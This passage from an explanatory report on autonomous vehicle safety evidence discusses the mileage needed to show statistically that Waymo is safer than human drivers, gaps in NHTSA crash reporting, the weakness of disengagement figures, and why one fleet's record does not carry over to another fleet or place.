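3 × 440 million = 1.3 billion miles

without killing a pedestrian to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below the national average. Provisional counts for later years are somewhat lower, which would make the required distance slightly longer.

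Waymo's 271.3 million miles are about a fifth of that. Average human drivers would be expected to kill 0.6 pedestrians over that distance, and would have a 54% chance of killing none. A record of no pedestrian deaths so far would therefore be little evidence that Waymo is safer than they are.

The national average is an imperfect benchmark because it includes motorways and empty country roads. If pedestrian deaths were twice as common per mile on the streets where Waymo operates, about 660 million miles would be enough. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, so the company added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, it would reach 1.3 billion miles in about five years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

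Even 1.3 billion miles might not be enough to show that a much safer fleet is safer. If its true rate of pedestrian deaths were 80% below the human average, it would still be expected to kill 0.6 people over that distance, so it would have only a 55% chance of killing none. One death would raise the required distance to about 2.1 billion miles.

A claim about fatal crashes of all kinds needs fewer miles, because they are more common. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million. A fleet could show that it beats that rate by driving 136 million miles without a fatal crash, which is half the distance Waymo has driven. But Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant finding about deaths, and it does not publish fatal crashes separately. At the human rate, Waymo would be expected to have had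 about six fatal crashes by now. One or more of its three crashes involving a serious injury or death may have been fatal, and if two were, the difference from the human rate could still be due to chance.

Waymo also cites simulations that reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The simulations are useful evidence about known dangers, but they cannot include deaths from a failure that only an automated vehicle would have.

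### What the federal crash reports leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from crash reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021, the order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The 30-second window includes crashes in which the driver or the software switched the system off just before the collision, which would otherwise look as if only a human had been driving.

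For driverless vehicles, the original order covered almost any physical contact, including a scrape in a car park. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, raised the threshold for property damage to roughly the level at which drivers have to call the police. Makers of driver assistance systems also no longer had to report crashes whose only serious outcome was a towed car. A fall in the number of reports after that date may therefore reflect the new rules rather than safer driving. According to Waymo, the new form also omitted the postcode of the crash until NHTSA restored it that September. Without it, researchers could not easily match those crashes to local crash rates for human drivers.

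NHTSA designed the order to find defects, not to compare crash rates, and this shows in the files. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents, because companies file updates and sometimes two companies report the same crash. Jang found further traps:

- Waymo records a driverless taxi as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote one. A search for vehicles with no operator from 2021 to 2024 therefore finds 455 Waymo crashes and one other.
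- Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle in 159. Operators often tow a car because it cannot resume driving itself, so a tow says little about how hard the impact was.
- The companies' written descriptions leave out facts that they enter elsewhere on the form. Jang used a language model to judge from the descriptions which crashes were worth reporting to the police. It rejected 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag had gone off, and in all 20 the description did not mention the airbag.

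Redaction removes further information. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read were partly blacked out, and in some cases the company had withheld the whole text. For a pedestrian crash, the description is often the only place to learn whether the person was in plain view or stepped out from behind a van. Without it, an outsider can still count the crash but cannot tell whether the detector missed the person.

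The largest gap is mileage, which the order does not require anyone to report. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because only Waymo's mileage was available in enough detail. Jang avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crashes instead of their rate. For example, crashes with no other vehicle make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of crashes with human drivers. But a fleet with a reassuring mix could still crash twice as often as human drivers do.

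For driver assistance systems, the missing mileage makes the counts nearly useless for comparing makers. Suppose one maker reports 300 pedestrian crashes and another reports 30. If customers drove 10 billion miles with the first system switched on and 500 million with the second, the second has twice the crash rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes Tesla's large share of these reports to the size of its fleet, not necessarily to a higher risk per mile. A fair comparison would also need to account for the type of road, because drivers tend to use such systems on motorways, where there are few pedestrians.

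Makers of driver assistance systems may not know about some crashes. A taxi company gets its vehicle back after every trip, but a carmaker depends on a signal from the customer's car, a complaint or a police inquiry. Cars often send this signal when an airbag goes off, but hitting a pedestrian may not be violent enough to set one off. A maker whose cars send little data can therefore look safer than one whose cars send a lot. Even Tesla, which is known for collecting data, has reported gaps in its crash data.

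Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage by month, place and whether anyone was supervising, and that NHTSA bar them from blacking out entire descriptions. A buyer can ask for the same things in a contract without waiting for a new rule.

### Why disengagement reports are weak evidence

Before companies had much of a crash record, journalists and investors often compared them by their disengagements, the times when the software hands over control or a test driver takes it. California required companies testing on its roads to report disengagements each year, and dividing miles driven by disengagements gives a figure that looks like a measure of reliability.

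The average distance between disengagements depends heavily on where a company tests and what it tells its drivers to do. One company might average 50,000 miles on wide suburban roads and another 5,000 in a crowded city centre with the same software. A cautious test driver who takes over whenever a pedestrian looks uncertain lowers the average, although she is doing her job well, while a driver distracted by her phone raises it because she takes over less often. If neither the driver nor the detector notices a pedestrian on the kerb, and the pedestrian happens to wait, the miss is not recorded.

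Disengagements become useful evidence when engineers work out what would have happened without them, as Waymo did in simulations of its Arizona test driving. An assessor should ask for such an analysis and disregard the average number of miles between disengagements.

### Fewer injuries and a new kind of failure

Waymo's taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses during the period in which the company reported 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. Both can be true because the bus fault put children at risk but, according to the recall filing, caused no collisions that would count in the injury record.

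A fault could injure people regularly without changing the headline figure much. If a new fault injured a pedestrian every 50 million miles, it would add about five crashes to Waymo's seven over 271.3 million miles, and the reduction would fall from 93% to 87%. The fleet would still be much safer than human drivers on average, but no regulator should accept the fault for that reason, because the company could correct it and the people it injured might not be those the fleet had spared. If they were mostly children near schools, parents there could be worse off even though the city as a whole had benefited.

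One bad software release can put the same fault in every taxi overnight, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people near one car. The injury record is slow to reveal such a fault because it pools many releases. Waymo accepts that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and relies on its safety case to judge each release. The public record therefore supports a conclusion about the service over several years, but provides much less evidence about the version installed last week. For this reason, the crash rate cannot replace testing before release or a search for small failures afterwards.

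### Why one fleet's record does not transfer to another

Cruise and Waymo once ran driverless taxis on many of the same streets in San Francisco. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Cruise's taxis crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, though the data covered less than a million driverless miles for Cruise and about a million for Waymo.

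The later IIHS figures support the same conclusion. Cruise's driverless taxis had 41 crashes that were possibly worth reporting to the police, nearly all in 2023. By Cruise's count, its fleet had driven just over five million miles by that autumn, so it had about 8 such crashes per million miles. In the San Francisco area, Waymo had six in 2.5 million miles up to the end of 2023, or 2.4 per million. The two companies drove at different hours and in different neighbourhoods, and Cruise's mileage is approximate, so the true ratio between their crash rates could be well below three. Even so, it would have been a serious mistake to approve Cruise on the basis of Waymo's record.

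A record may not carry over to a new place either. According to Quartz, analysts object that Waymo's taxis drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo replies that it compares the taxis with human drivers in the same areas. That makes the comparison fair for those areas but does not show that the result holds elsewhere. The published comparison leaves out motorways, and Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snow. The reduction in injury crashes also ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, partly because human drivers' rates of such crashes differ so much between cities.

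A new fleet can at least build its own injury record fairly quickly. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers injure a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles, so by the rule of three, a new fleet on similar streets would need about 9 million miles without such a crash to show that it does better. For cyclists, it would need about 13 million miles. Until then, its safety case has to rest on its own tests and safeguards.
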